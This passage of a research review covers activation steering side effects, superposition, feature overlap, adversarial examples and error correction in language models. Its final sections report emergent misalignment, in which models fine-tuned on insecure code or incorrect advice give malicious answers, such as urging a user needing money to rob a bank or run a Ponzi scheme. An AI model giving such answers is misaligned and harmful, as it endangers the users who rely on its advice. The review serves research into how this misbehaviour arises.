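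To see whether angles could have predicted these effects, Ong and colleagues fitted a straight line from cosine similarity to side effect while leaving out one behaviour, and then used the line to predict every side effect involving that behaviour. The table gives the share of variance that the predictions explained (R²), for the ordinary cosine and for two corrected versions:

| Model | Ordinary cosine | Without the directions' main shared component | After whitening |
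|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.061 | 0.056 | 0.215 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.009 | 0.231 | 0.232 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.194 | 0.029 | 0.17 |

The ordinary cosine explains at most 19% of the variance in the side effects, and the best alternative explains 23%. An R² of 0.23 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.48, so the angles contain some information. But removing the shared component reveals most of the signal in Gemma 3 12B and eliminates most of it in Qwen2.5 7B, so we can't tell which version of the cosine best predicts the side effects without measuring them first.

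Two separate halves of the prompts gave similar side effects, with rank correlations of 0.73 to 0.86, so random measurement error is not the main reason for the low figures. However, the scores depend on the judging model, and a human rater's ordering of the answers agreed well with the judge's on only 4 of 15 behaviours.

The results also undermine the common safety check of measuring a steering direction's cosine similarity to the model's refusal direction. A low similarity was no evidence that steering would leave the model's refusals unchanged.

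### Why A can move B without B moving A

In Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours with significant effects in both directions, the two effects had opposite signs in 18% to 26% of pairs. Cosine similarity is symmetric, so for these pairs it predicts the same sign in both directions and must be wrong about one of them.

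The approximation at the start of this section shows how such a pair can arise. Take two steering directions in a plane, **v**_A = (1, 0) and **v**_B = (0.6, 0.8), which have a cosine similarity of 0.6. Suppose the rest of the model reads A along (1, −1) and B along (0.5, 0.875). Adding one unit of each then gives:

| Direction added | Change in A | Change in B |
|---|---|---|
| **v**_A | +1 | +0.5 |
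| **v**_B | −0.2 | +1 |

Steering along each direction changes its own behaviour as intended, but steering along A also increases behaviour B, while steering along B decreases behaviour A. This happens because the directions for writing and reading a feature differ, as Garg and colleagues described using the examples "cat" and "happy".

Asymmetry can't account for the whole shortfall. A symmetric measure can at best predict the average of the two effects in each pair. In these models, the averages retain about 60% of the total squared effect, so a symmetric measure could have explained much more than 23%. The 60% figure is somewhat high because it includes each behaviour's effect on itself.

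Another reason is that some behaviours are easier to move than others. The affected behaviour alone explains 34% to 49% of the variance in the size of the side effects, while the steered behaviour alone explains 5% to 15%. The cosine similarity between two directions contains no information about this sensitivity.

Different steering directions can also have similar effects. A single pattern, in which answers become more elaborate or more terse, accounts for about 64% of the variance in the side effects. Two perpendicular steering directions could both make answers more elaborate, which would raise the scores for initiative, examples and explanation.

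### Forecasting with reading directions

Ong and colleagues built a forecast that treats the two behaviours differently. From ordinary, unsteered text, they estimated a matrix **W** that carries a change at the steered layer forward by four or five layers. They also trained a linear probe **r**_B to recognise each behaviour there. The predicted effect of A on B is

$$\mathbf{r}_B\cdot(\mathbf{W}\mathbf{v}_A)$$

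For steered behaviours held out from the forecast, the rank correlation between the predicted and measured order of side effects averaged between 0.35 and 0.39 in the three models, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for the ordinary cosine.

The new method's advantage over the cosine almost disappears if one only needs to know whether a behaviour will go up or down. Among the tenth of pairs with the largest predicted effects, the new method got the sign right in 68%, 78% and 71% of cases, and the cosine in 66%, 75% and 67%. These differences are within the statistical uncertainty. Unlike the cosine, though, the new method also covers behaviours for which no steering direction works.

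Using the actual change in the activations instead of the predicted change clearly improved the forecast in only one case, so the probes were the main weakness. When the researchers fitted the reading directions to the results of steering, and tested them on a steered behaviour they had left out of the fitting, the rank correlations rose to between 0.65 and 0.70. This suggests that the side effects depend largely on how the steered activation lines up with certain directions, but that these differ from the directions used to recognise a behaviour in ordinary text.

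### Crowded features

An SAE lets researchers compare a feature with thousands of others at once. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) asked whether features with many close neighbours are easier to steer. They measured crowding as a feature's mean cosine similarity to its 50 nearest decoder vectors. They measured how hard a feature was to steer by the lowest strength, from a fixed list, that raised a model's refusal rate by ten percentage points.

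A negative rank correlation in the table means that crowded features needed less steering:

| Model and layer | Features tested | Never reached the target | Correlation, all features | Correlation, without those that never reached it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | 100 | 12 | −0.21 | −0.29 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 22 | 100 | 27 | −0.22 | −0.51 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 75 | 2 | −0.52 | −0.55 |
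| Gemma 2 9B, layer 36 | 100 | 46 | −0.26 | −0.33 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 15 | 300 | 0 | −0.19 | −0.19 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 23 | 300 | 0 | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| Qwen3 8B, layer 18 | 113 | 15 | +0.28 | about 0 |

The strongest correlation, −0.546 in Gemma 2 9B, hardly depends on which features are included. But in layer 22 of Gemma 2 2B, leaving out the 27 features that never reached the target more than doubles the correlation. Those features are the hardest to steer, so the column for all features is the fairer guide for someone choosing a feature in advance.

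In Qwen3 8B, crowding was associated with never reaching the target, the reverse of the usual pattern, and it did not predict the order of the other features by required strength. In layer 15 of Llama, similarity to the nearest neighbour predicted this order slightly better than crowding did, with a correlation of −0.27. In every model, the relationship concerns only the order of the features. A regression to predict the required strength itself explained almost none of its variation.

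Khan and colleagues suggest that steering a crowded feature also activates its neighbours. If 50 neighbours have an average cosine of 0.21 with the steered feature, adding 5 units along that feature raises their readings by about 1 on average. If the neighbours also contribute to refusal, their effects would add up. In Gemma 2 9B, the neighbours of easily steered features were 3.4 times as closely aligned with the average refusal direction as the neighbours of other features.

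But a feature whose neighbours all point towards refusal probably points that way itself. It would then need less steering even if its neighbours had no effect. Comparing features that are equally aligned with refusal but differ in crowding would help separate the two explanations.

Crowding also depends partly on the dictionary. For layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, enlarging the dictionary from 16,384 to 65,536 features raised the average similarity to the nearest neighbour from 0.39 to 0.55. The correlation between crowding and steering cost became stronger, which suggests that steering cost depends on how crowded a feature is relative to others in its dictionary.

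### Does crowding also cause side effects?

If steering a feature also moves its neighbours, the features that are easiest to steer should also have the most side effects. Khan and colleagues did not measure side effects, but Duan did, for 300 SAE features in each of four models. Duan added each feature's decoder vector at the last token of a Wikipedia text and measured side effects as changes in a fixed set of SAE features at a later layer.

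The geometric property that best predicted how many later features steering would disturb varied by model. In GPT-2, it was crowding, with a rank correlation of 0.47. In Pythia 70M and Llama 3.1 8B, it was how much the decoder vector would change the output scores if it went straight to the output, with correlations of 0.39 and 0.46. Prediction was weaker overall in Gemma 2 2B.

Duan then used geometric measurements alone to select features that should steer cleanly and features that should not, and steered both groups on new texts. Consistency in the table is the average absolute cosine similarity between a feature's effect on the output scores in one text and its average effect over all texts. Each cell gives the result for the supposedly clean features, then for the others:

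| Model | Layers left after steering | Consistency | Later features disturbed, per unit of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 1 | 0.84, 0.82 | 0.70, 0.73 |
| GPT-2 small | 4 | 0.61, 0.54 | 3.49, 4.01 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 13 | 0.20, 0.21 | 0.44, 0.44 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15 | 0.22, 0.21 | 0.22, 0.27 |

Selecting features by their geometry improved both measures only in GPT-2, where the features chosen as clean disturbed 13% fewer later features. The improvement for Llama was no longer significant after correcting for multiple tests, although also using other statistics to select features gave a clearer improvement.

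The differences between models are much larger than the differences between the groups. In Pythia, a feature changes the output in nearly the same way whatever the text, while in Gemma and Llama the change depends mostly on the text. The number of remaining layers is one likely reason, since each can make the gradient depend more on the context. But the models also differ in size and kind of SAE, so these four cases aren't enough to isolate the cause.

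### One feature, many effects

Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, studied this dependence on context directly. Their method, Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis, maps the changes that a feature causes in the output instead of the feature's direction. They removed the same feature from many contexts in which it was active, after layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, and recorded how the scores of the possible next tokens changed:

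$$\boldsymbol{\Delta}=F(\bar{\mathbf{h}}-z_j\mathbf{d}_j)-F(\bar{\mathbf{h}})$$

Here **h̄** is the SAE's reconstruction of the activation, *z*_j is the feature's coefficient, **d**_j is its decoder vector, and *F* stands for all remaining layers. Starting from the reconstruction keeps the SAE's errors out of the comparison. Removing a feature always changes the layer 12 activation along the same line, so any further variety in the effects must come from the later layers.

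Hoang and colleagues found that the effects of one feature rarely all lie along one direction in the space of output scores, as they would if the feature acted like a simple control knob. This was true of all three kinds of SAE they tested. The effects could change sign between contexts, fall into several groups, spread over a few dimensions or scatter with no clear structure.

The difference is partly explained by what a feature does. Some features are tied to fixed information, such as which country a city is in. Their effects were more often limited to a few dimensions, though usually more than one. Other features help perform operations on whatever the prompt contains. For example, a prompt might contain a random sequence of words followed by "enlarged", then repeat the sequence, so that the model has to predict "enlarged" again. A feature that helps with this copying makes "enlarged"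 more likely in one prompt and a different word more likely in the next. The effects of these features were mostly scattered.

The copying features may still behave predictably. Removing one might have the same effect every time on how often the model copies correctly. The scatter appears because the analysis compares scores for individual tokens, and the correct token keeps changing. The two groups of features also differ greatly in size. For one SAE, the researchers identified 12,900 features for the countries that cities are in but only 5 for copying.

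### When angles are a good guide

The studies of word scales and the study of behaviours probably conflict mainly because they used different kinds of direction and measured the effects differently. The word-scale studies derived directions from pairs of opposites and tested them on a choice between two such words, so a direction that separates "kind" from "cruel" is likely to point nearly the same way as the gradient for that choice. In the behaviour study, the researchers steered at every token, and the model could write thousands of tokens in response. A slightly different opening can lead to a different answer, and the scores reflect the whole text.

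The measured size of a side effect also depends on the unit. An increase of 1 in the log-odds, or logit, raises a probability from 50% to 73%, but from 99% only to 99.6%. In Kozlowski and Boutyline's test of Qwen3 1.7B, many pairs of scales seemed to have almost no side effects when measured in probability, because the model's original answers were already close to 0% or 100%. When measured in logits, the effects no longer clustered around zero.

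The depth at which a model is steered has no simple influence on how well geometry predicts the effects. In a smaller version of their study, Ong and colleagues steered each behaviour at its own layer, and the cosine explained none of the variance, even after they translated the directions to a common layer. In Duan's comparison, angles predicted more when fewer layers remained, as would be expected if the gradient is more stable there. In Gemma 2, however, the link between crowding and the unwanted effects of steering was weak or absent near the output, where pushes of a standard strength were often either too weak to reach the target or so strong that the text became incoherent.

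Predicting the total disturbance may be easier than predicting a particular side effect. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) defines collateral damage as the average squared change along directions other than the target. In Qwen2.5 14B, this measure had a correlation stronger than −0.9 with accuracy on each of six benchmarks. However, stronger steering would both increase the disturbance and lower accuracy, so the correlation doesn't show that the angles between features were responsible.

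Ong and colleagues cite a study of personality traits in which making the steering directions perpendicular did not remove side effects, which suggests that overlap between the directions was not the main cause. Under the approximation for small pushes, a steering direction can still affect other behaviours when it is perpendicular to their steering directions, because it can line up with the gradients of those behaviours.

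## Accidental overlap between unrelated features

When steering a word towards "beautiful" also makes a model call it "kind", the overlap between the two features' directions may reflect a real association. Superposition also makes unrelated features overlap, because there are more features than dimensions. This overlap should affect the model's outputs unless later layers filter out the interference.

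### Leakage between features with unrelated meanings

In *Signal in the Noise*, Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025) looked for such leakage in two small models, Pythia 70M and GPT-2 Small. They used public SAEs with 32,768 features each and measured overlap as the cosine similarity between two feature directions. To find out whether two features were related, they had a language model describe each feature, turned the descriptions into vectors with a text-embedding model, and compared the vectors. They then grouped features with similar descriptions and paired each target feature (180 in Pythia and 480 in GPT-2) only with features from other groups.

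Their main measure of leakage compares the model's predictions with the set *T* of tokens that activate the target feature most:

$$c=\sum_t P(t)\,\max_{t'\in T}\cos(\mathbf{e}_t,\mathbf{e}_{t'})$$

Here P(t) is the probability that the next token is *t*, and **e** is a token's embedding. The score rises when the model gives more probability to tokens whose embeddings resemble the target's.

Gong and colleagues intervened in four places, first by steering along the direction of the overlapping feature. This shifted the predictions towards the target, and more so for pairs with a higher cosine similarity, even after they corrected for how similar the descriptions were. They used random features as a control. The effect was much weaker in GPT-2 than in Pythia.

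Second, they steered along gradients for tokens that strongly activate the overlapping feature. This had roughly ten times the effect, but the effect hardly depended on the cosine similarity. The target feature's own gradient was also less effective than those of the overlapping features. If leakage through overlap were responsible, the target's own gradient should have worked best, so this experiment is poor evidence for leakage.

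In the third intervention, the researchers put short pieces of text that activate the overlapping feature in front of the prompt, without changing the model's internals. The shift was weaker than with steering along gradients but again grew with the overlap. Finally, they amplified or silenced single neurons, and neurons connected to more features tended to change the output more. Amplifying neurons connected to more than 500 features had a very large effect, but silencing them had less effect than silencing neurons with fewer connections.

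### Overlap that transfers to larger models

Gong and colleagues then took overlapping features that they had found in both small models and tried the matching text on larger ones. The table shows how often tokens of the target type, such as place names, rose into the model's top 30 predictions:

| Target | Model | Text for the target itself | High overlap | Low overlap | Random text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
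| Locations | Llama 3.1 8B | 33.8% | 20.8% | 19.6% | 18.2% |
| Locations | Gemma 2 9B | 10.2% | 12.7% | 11.4% | 10.7% |
| Locations | Llama 3.1 70B | 37.2% | 28.2% | 23.1% | 24.5% |
| Numbers | Llama 3.1 8B | 56.0% | 31.9% | 32.9% | 30.6% |
| Numbers | Gemma 2 9B | 48.4% | 29.9% | 30.6% | 27.2% |
| Numbers | Llama 3.1 70B | 25.6% | 8.9% | 6.7% | 7.1% |
| Science | Llama 3.1 8B | 49.7% | 20.1% | 19.0% | 17.9% |
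| Science | Gemma 2 9B | 46.8% | 20.4% | 19.3% | 20.2% |
| Science | Llama 3.1 70B | 67.3% | 48.2% | 43.6% | 42.2% |

Text for features with high overlap beat random text in all nine comparisons, eight of them statistically significant, but never by more than 6 percentage points. Transfer was unclear for several other kinds of target. The small models themselves did not always show the effect. In GPT-2, high-overlap text raised number tokens in 30.3% of cases, compared with 34.7% for random text. It is hard to see why a weakness found in GPT-2 would be easier to detect in Llama.

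Steering the larger models with gradients succeeded more than 95% of the time for locations, names and emotions, once the researchers had tuned the strength. But the same method worked in the small models regardless of overlap, so this success does not show that the larger models have the same overlaps.

If some overlaps do transfer, they are probably not accidental. In their follow-up analysis, Gong and colleagues examined overlaps with a cosine similarity above 0.4, which random packing cannot produce. With 32,768 random directions in GPT-2's 768 dimensions, the largest cosine similarity among the about 540 million pairs would be around 0.21. The training data or the way SAEs divide up activations must have brought these features together.

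The researchers used two language models to look for indirect connections in 459,229 such pairs. At least one model found a plausible connection in 27.7% of them, which leaves most pairs unexplained. In a stricter test, a model compared a high-overlap pair with a low-overlap pair whose descriptions were equally similar. It judged the high-overlap pair more related 64.3% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The text descriptions therefore miss some real relationships. For example, both models rejected a pair that linked Beethoven with frustration, but the researchers suggest that texts about his deafness could connect them.

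### Adversarial examples

The errors from many small overlaps normally partly cancel, but someone who chooses the input can change each feature in the direction that makes the errors add up.

This makes superposition a possible cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly so that a network misclassifies them but a person would not. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, vulnerability to such changes more than tripled as superposition formed. Two later studies varied superposition more systematically, but in toy networks and image classifiers rather than language models.

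Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, trained 30 toy autoencoders with 100 features and 20 dimensions, each on data of a different sparsity. Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable. To test the reverse effect, they added adversarial examples to the training data, which made the networks more robust and reduced superposition. The average overlap between features in an ordinary network was about twice that in a robust one.

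Two findings suggest that the arrangement of features matters as well as the amount of overlap. Vulnerability dipped at the sparsity level where features formed opposite pairs. The robust networks were often harder to fool than ordinary networks with the same amount of superposition.

Gorton and Lewis could not directly change the superposition in ResNet18, a real image classifier, so they compared versions that other researchers had trained to resist image changes of different sizes. SAEs reconstructed the activations of the more robust versions more accurately, which they interpret as a sign of less superposition. However, a network that has learned to ignore fine detail may represent fewer features, which would also make its activations easier to reconstruct.

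Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used a task where the correct answer is always known. Each input contains some evidence for each of several classes, and the network has to name the class with the most. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, they found no adversarial examples in 1,000 attempts. When it had fewer dimensions than classes, they found many, and the input changes that fooled the network closely matched those predicted from the overlaps between classes, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97.

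They also varied which classes tended to have evidence at the same time, and tested whether an adversarial example for one network fooled another trained from a different random starting point:

| Evidence in the training data | Arrangement of classes across networks | Examples that transferred |
|---|---|---|
| Independent for each class | Varied widely | 5% |
| Correlated within pairs of classes | Partly the same | 33% |
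| Correlated between neighbours round a cycle | Nearly identical | 98% |

This demonstrates, in a controlled setting, how overlap can transfer between models. Correlations in the data force different networks into the same arrangement, so they make the same errors. When the data don't determine the arrangement, each network has its own overlaps and the errors rarely transfer. If the same holds for language models, the overlaps that Gong and colleagues found in both of their models reflect something in the training text.

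Stevinson and colleagues also trained vision transformers on ordinary images and narrowed the last layer before the class scores. For CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, they compared how each adversarial change affected the other classes with the effects predicted from the overlaps. The correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. Some of the high correlation is unavoidable, because a network that computes ten class scores from two numbers cannot change one score without changing others. The two-dimensional version was also only 58.7% accurate. But strong weight decay had a similar effect without a narrow layer, reducing the number of dimensions the network effectively used from 29 to 6 and raising the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79.

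Even the classifiers with ten dimensions had adversarial examples, and overlap between classes explained little about those examples. Stevinson and colleagues acknowledge that superposition, though enough to cause adversarial examples, may not be the only cause.

Other researchers attribute adversarial examples to many small changes adding up in a nearly linear network, to the shape of the boundaries between classes, or to predictive patterns in the data that people can't see. The last explanation is supported by the finding that networks trained on adversarial images with the wrong labels still learn to classify normal images, which suggests that the changes contain real evidence for the wrong class. Gorton and Lewis argue that superposition can also explain this finding, because an adversarial change activates combinations of features that are useful on normal images. These explanations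 are compatible. For instance, small effects add up because the network is nearly linear, while the overlaps between features determine which changes have an effect.

### Activation plateaus

If superposition constantly causes small errors, a model that computes over many layers needs some way to stop them from growing. If small changes to an activation had almost no effect on the output, that would suggest the model filters out such errors.

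In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) tested how changing an activation in GPT-2 Small affects the model's output. They took an activation from an early layer, rotated it towards a random direction while keeping its length fixed, and ran the remaining layers. The output probabilities barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. When they started from an artificial activation with the same mean and covariance as real ones, the output changed as soon as the rotation began. They call the region around a real activation where the output barely changes an activation plateau.

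*Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) found that these regions appear during training and become more sharply defined with more training and in larger models. *Activation plateaus* (2025) describes how moving gradually from one real input's activation to another's can likewise have little effect on the output for most of the way and then change it suddenly.

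A threshold could produce these plateaus. The pentagon network used a negative bias and a ReLU to remove weak false readings, and the same step would remove small random disturbances. But plateaus are not specific to superposition. A reader of the 2024 report pointed out that any model that works well has to give similar outputs for similar inputs, so we should expect plateaus around real activations. Heimersheim agreed that the results could not show whether the model uses superposition, but said the objection doesn't explain how the model suppresses the changes.

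Another result from GPT-2 counts against the idea that a simple threshold on SAE features produces the plateaus. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) built artificial activations by adding up SAE features, and these activations did not have plateaus. Either the SAE features differ from the ones the model uses, or the plateaus depend on something else that real activations have in common.

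### Does the model filter features differently from noise?

A useful filter has to remove interference while letting real features through. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) tested for such a filter in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* by comparing pushes along one feature direction with pushes split between two.

Suppose later layers ignore any change in a feature's reading below 0.3. A push of 0.4 along one feature would affect them. A push of the same length halfway between two perpendicular features would change each reading by only 0.28, so later layers would ignore both changes. In a random direction in 4,096 dimensions, the push would typically change a feature's reading by about 0.006. This kind of filter therefore makes a model more sensitive to single features than to mixtures of them.

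The researchers rotated activations at layer 2 of Gemma 2 9B and recorded the angle at which the second-to-last layer changed by more than a set amount. They did this for two directions separately, which gave the angles α₁ and α₂, and then for mixtures of the two. They fitted the results with

$$\left(\frac{\sin\alpha\,\cos\varphi}{\sin\alpha_1}\right)^{p}+\left(\frac{\sin\alpha\,\sin\varphi}{\sin\alpha_2}\right)^{p}=1$$

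where φ sets the proportions of the mixture and α is the angle at which the mixture crosses the threshold. If *p* is 2, mixtures are no harder to notice than single directions. As *p* grows, each direction behaves more as if it had its own threshold. For two equally sensitive directions, an equal mixture needs a push 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as large as either direction alone, which is 1.41 times for fully separate thresholds.

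The value *p* = 2 is also a dividing line in theory. A filter for superposition has to single out more features than the activation space has dimensions. It can't do this at *p* = 2, because a single matrix then determines the response to every direction, and that matrix has at most as many independent directions as the space has dimensions.

| Kind of direction | Mean *p* (95% interval) | Median *p* | Extra push for an equal mixture, at the median |
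|---|---|---|---|
| Averages over contrasting prompts | 2.42 (2.29 to 2.62) | 2.30 | 4.6% |
| SAE decoder vectors | 2.28 (2.14 to 2.47) | 2.19 | 3.1% |
| Directions chosen for a large effect (MELBO) | 2.21 (2.01 to 2.42) | 2.16 | 2.6% |
| Averages over randomly paired prompts | 2.05 (2.00 to 2.10) | 2.02 | 0.3% |
| Principal components | 2.03 (1.94 to 2.12) | 1.97 | −0.5% |
| Random directions | 2.03 (2.00 to 2.07) | 2.02 | 0.3% |

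The first row used 318 pairs made from 33 features, including gender, wealth and French. The fourth row is the best control for the first, because it uses the same procedure on prompts that share no concept. The MELBO result is less informative, because a search for directions with the largest effect tends to find peaks of sensitivity, and mixtures of two peaks are likely to have less effect whatever the cause.

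The result for contrasting prompts also held in five other open models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, and for different layers, thresholds and types of text. Gradually rotating the feature directions towards random ones lowered *p* steadily from about 2.4 to 2.

Even so, the preference for single features is slight. A mixture needs about 5% more push, compared with the 41% expected if each feature had its own threshold. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim argue that the true figure may be higher because their directions only approximate the model's features. In a toy network with known features, *p* was 3 to 3.4 for the true directions, but 2.3 to 2.6 for directions with a cosine of about 0.8 to them.

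The researchers also discuss explanations that don't involve filtering each feature. Plateaus might reflect a general robustness that training produces, or the model might pull any unusual activation back towards the curved region where normal activations lie. In preliminary tests, searching for directions with a high *p* turned up many that did not otherwise behave like features, so a high *p* alone does not identify a feature. The experiment shows that these models respond differently to some directions than to others, as error correction would require. It does not measure how much interference from overlapping features the models remove, because the researchers selected pairs with little overlap and made them exactly perpendicular.

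### Weights that exist only because of overlap

Overlap between features also creates connections that serve no purpose. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025), an informal note from Anthropic, describes how these connections affect researchers who try to read a model's computation from its weights.

In the toy autoencoder, the effective weight from one feature to another is the dot product of their vectors, and the matrix **W**ᵀ**W** contains all these weights. Each feature should affect only its own output, so the ideal weights are 1 from each feature to itself and 0 everywhere else. In the pentagon whose vectors have a squared length of 1.447, each feature has a weight of 1.447 to itself, 0.447 to each of its two neighbours and −1.17 to each of the other two features. Of the 25 weights, 20 are interference weights, which exist only because the vectors overlap.

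When only the first feature is active, the bias and the ReLU remove all the false readings. The network has not learned to suppress the third feature whenever the first is active, though someone who looked only at these numbers might think so. The interference weights are still part of the network, and they change the output if two features are active together, whether by chance or because someone chose an input that activates both.

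Olah and colleagues trained two toy networks with 100 features and 20 dimensions from different random starting points, and compared the weights. The useful weights were clearly positive in both networks, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. With longer training, the interference weights became more regular but still did not match. This mismatch would be expected if the overlap were accidental. Gong and colleagues, by contrast, selected only overlap that appeared in two models.

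Researchers can't simply discard the small weights, because some useful weights can be as small as interference weights. Olah and colleagues found this overlap in a second toy network, which had 128 features in 16 dimensions and let features affect one another in useful ways. Earlier work at Anthropic had found the same problem in a one-layer language model, for a feature that recognises base64, a way of writing binary data as text.

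One way to separate useful overlap from accidental overlap is to ask what the weights would be if every feature had its own dimension. Another is to remove a single weight and check whether the network's loss rises. An advantage of the second test is that it would count the overlap between "December" and "Christmas" as useful if it improves the reconstruction. Both tests are impractical for large models, since a dictionary with 10 million features has 100 trillion possible connections between two layers. Estimates that need less computation, such as a weight's average effect on ordinary text, looked promising in the toy networks.

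Anthropic's researchers have mostly avoided the problem by tracing how a model produces its answer to one prompt at a time, so they only have to consider the features active on that prompt. This only shows how the model handles that prompt, rather than how it works in general. Olah and colleagues think interference weights probably matter much less for alignment than useful ones do, but say they are not fully convinced.

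### Ordinary inputs and chosen ones

On ordinary text, accidental overlap probably has little effect on any single output. Few features are active at once, their errors partly cancel, and the plateaus show that small disturbances barely change a model's output. This evidence is indirect, because nobody has measured how many of a language model's errors come from accidental overlap. The combined effect could still be considerable. If Liu and colleagues are right that interference explains why wider models predict text better, many small errors add up to a measurable part of the loss.

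Unlike ordinary inputs, deliberately chosen ones can make the errors from overlap point the same way. This is enough to cause failures in toy networks, and it explains much of the structure of the failures in image classifiers with narrow layers. For language models, the best direct evidence is a gain of a few percentage points that Gong and colleagues achieved with selected text, but the overlaps behind that result were probably not accidental. A better test would be to train two language models on the same data from different starting points, find overlaps that only one of them has, and check whether inputs built from those overlaps affect only that model.

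## Narrow fine-tuning that spreads to harmful behaviour

Overlap between features could matter more during fine-tuning than on any single input, because every training step can push the model in the same direction. Some researchers think this explains emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions.

Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code, and the model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues got the same result by fine-tuning on incorrect advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. After training on bad advice about cars, GPT-4o told a user who needed money quickly to rob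 a bank or start a Ponzi scheme.

### Gradient spillover

Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*, propose that training a model to write insecure code also strengthens any features that happen to lie close to "insecure code" in activation space. Suppose that fine-tuning moves the activation by α units along the unit vector **d**_insecure. The reading of another feature *j* then changes by

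$$\Delta f_j=\mathbf{d}_j\cdot\Delta\mathbf{h}\approx\alpha\,(\mathbf{d}_j\cdot\mathbf{d}_{\text{insecure}})=\alpha\cos\theta_j$$

where θ_j is the angle between the two directions. Minegishi and colleagues call this gradient spillover. It is the interference formula again, with a training update in place of an active feature.

The derivation assumes that the same vector writes and reads each feature, but the SAEs in the study have separate encoder and decoder weights. They also set weak readings to zero, so a small push may not activate a neighbouring feature.

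It also assumes that the update lies along a single feature, but training moves the activation in whatever direction makes the example's next tokens more likely. For a line of Python, that direction probably combines many features, most of which also occur in secure code.

A further gap is that fine-tuning changes weights, whereas the derivation treats it as a change to the activation. Consider one layer with input **x** on a training example, and let **g** be the gradient of the loss at its output. A training step with learning rate η adds −η**gx**ᵀ to the weights. For a new question with input **x**′, the reading of feature *j* then changes by

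$$\Delta f_j(\mathbf{x}')=-\eta\,(\mathbf{d}_j\cdot\mathbf{g})\,(\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{x}')$$

The first bracket is the overlap that Minegishi and colleagues discuss. The second is the overlap between the training prompt and the new question, as in Hinton and colleagues' example of chimpanzees and gorillas. If a question about gender roles had no overlap with a programming request, this update would not change the model's answer to it, no matter how close "insecure code" was to "toxic".

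Minegishi and colleagues suggest that the two features are close because online discussions of bad coding practices often contain angry or abusive language. Features that occur together can end up with overlapping directions, as "December" and "Christmas" did in small networks.

### Similarity and harm in five models

Minegishi and colleagues used public SAEs to pick the 100 features whose activity best distinguished insecure code from secure code, the 100 that best distinguished secure code from insecure code, and 100 for toxic text. They measured the cosine similarity between each code feature and its closest toxic feature, then averaged the results. They then fine-tuned each model, asked it eight questions such as "What is your wish?", and had GPT-4o score the answers. An answer counted as misaligned if it was coherent but scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment with human values. None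 of the models gave misaligned answers before fine-tuning.

| Model | Similarity to toxic: secure code | Similarity to toxic: insecure code | Misaligned answers after secure code | Misaligned answers after insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.047 | 0.209 | 56 | 97 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.044 | 0.173 | 16 | 63 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.051 | 0.139 | 0 | 6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.045 | 0.303 | 11 | 35 |
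| gpt-oss 20B | 0.076 | 0.168 | 11 | 81 |

In every model, insecure code was closer to toxic features than secure code was, and it produced more misaligned answers. In Gemma 2 2B, the same contrast appeared between incorrect and correct advice on health, careers and law. Similarity to toxic features was 0.25 to 0.28 for incorrect advice and about 0.05 for correct advice. Incorrect advice also caused more misalignment than insecure code did.

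The comparison between models is much less convincing. Llama has the highest similarity but only 35 misaligned answers, while Gemma 2 2B has 97. Across the five models, the correlation between the similarity for insecure code and the number of misaligned answers is 0.03. Minegishi and colleagues point out that the two rise together within the Gemma family, but with only three Gemma models, this would happen by chance one time in six.

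Some of the mismatch may come from the measurements. The models have different SAEs, and cosine similarities depend on the dictionary. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) note that misalignment rates measured in this way also depend on the few questions asked, the judge and the thresholds. They also found that models with similar overall rates can misbehave in very different ways.

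Secure code is also a problem for the theory. After training on it, Gemma 2 2B gave 56 misaligned answers, more than half as many as after training on insecure code, although the secure-code features were no closer to the toxic ones than random directions would be. (The highest of 100 random cosines is usually about 2.5 standard deviations above zero, or 0.052 in this model's 2,304 dimensions.) Other harmless data can have a similar effect. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for stronger evidence in misalignment research, reports misalignment in 5.9% of coherent answers after training on unusual aesthetic preferences, compared with 4.0% in earlier work on insecure code. Something other than closeness to toxic features must cause part of the effect.

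### Packed together or related in meaning?

The similarity for insecure code is far above chance. The cosine of 0.209 in Gemma 2 2B is about ten standard deviations from zero, and the 0.303 in Llama is about 19. A shortage of dimensions does not force two features this close together, so the overlap probably has another cause.

One possible reason is that insecure code and abuse share a component of meaning, such as "harmful to the reader", just as "mammal" and "bird" both contain "animal". Training on insecure code would then strengthen that component directly. This would happen even in a model with a separate dimension for every component, so it would not depend on superposition.

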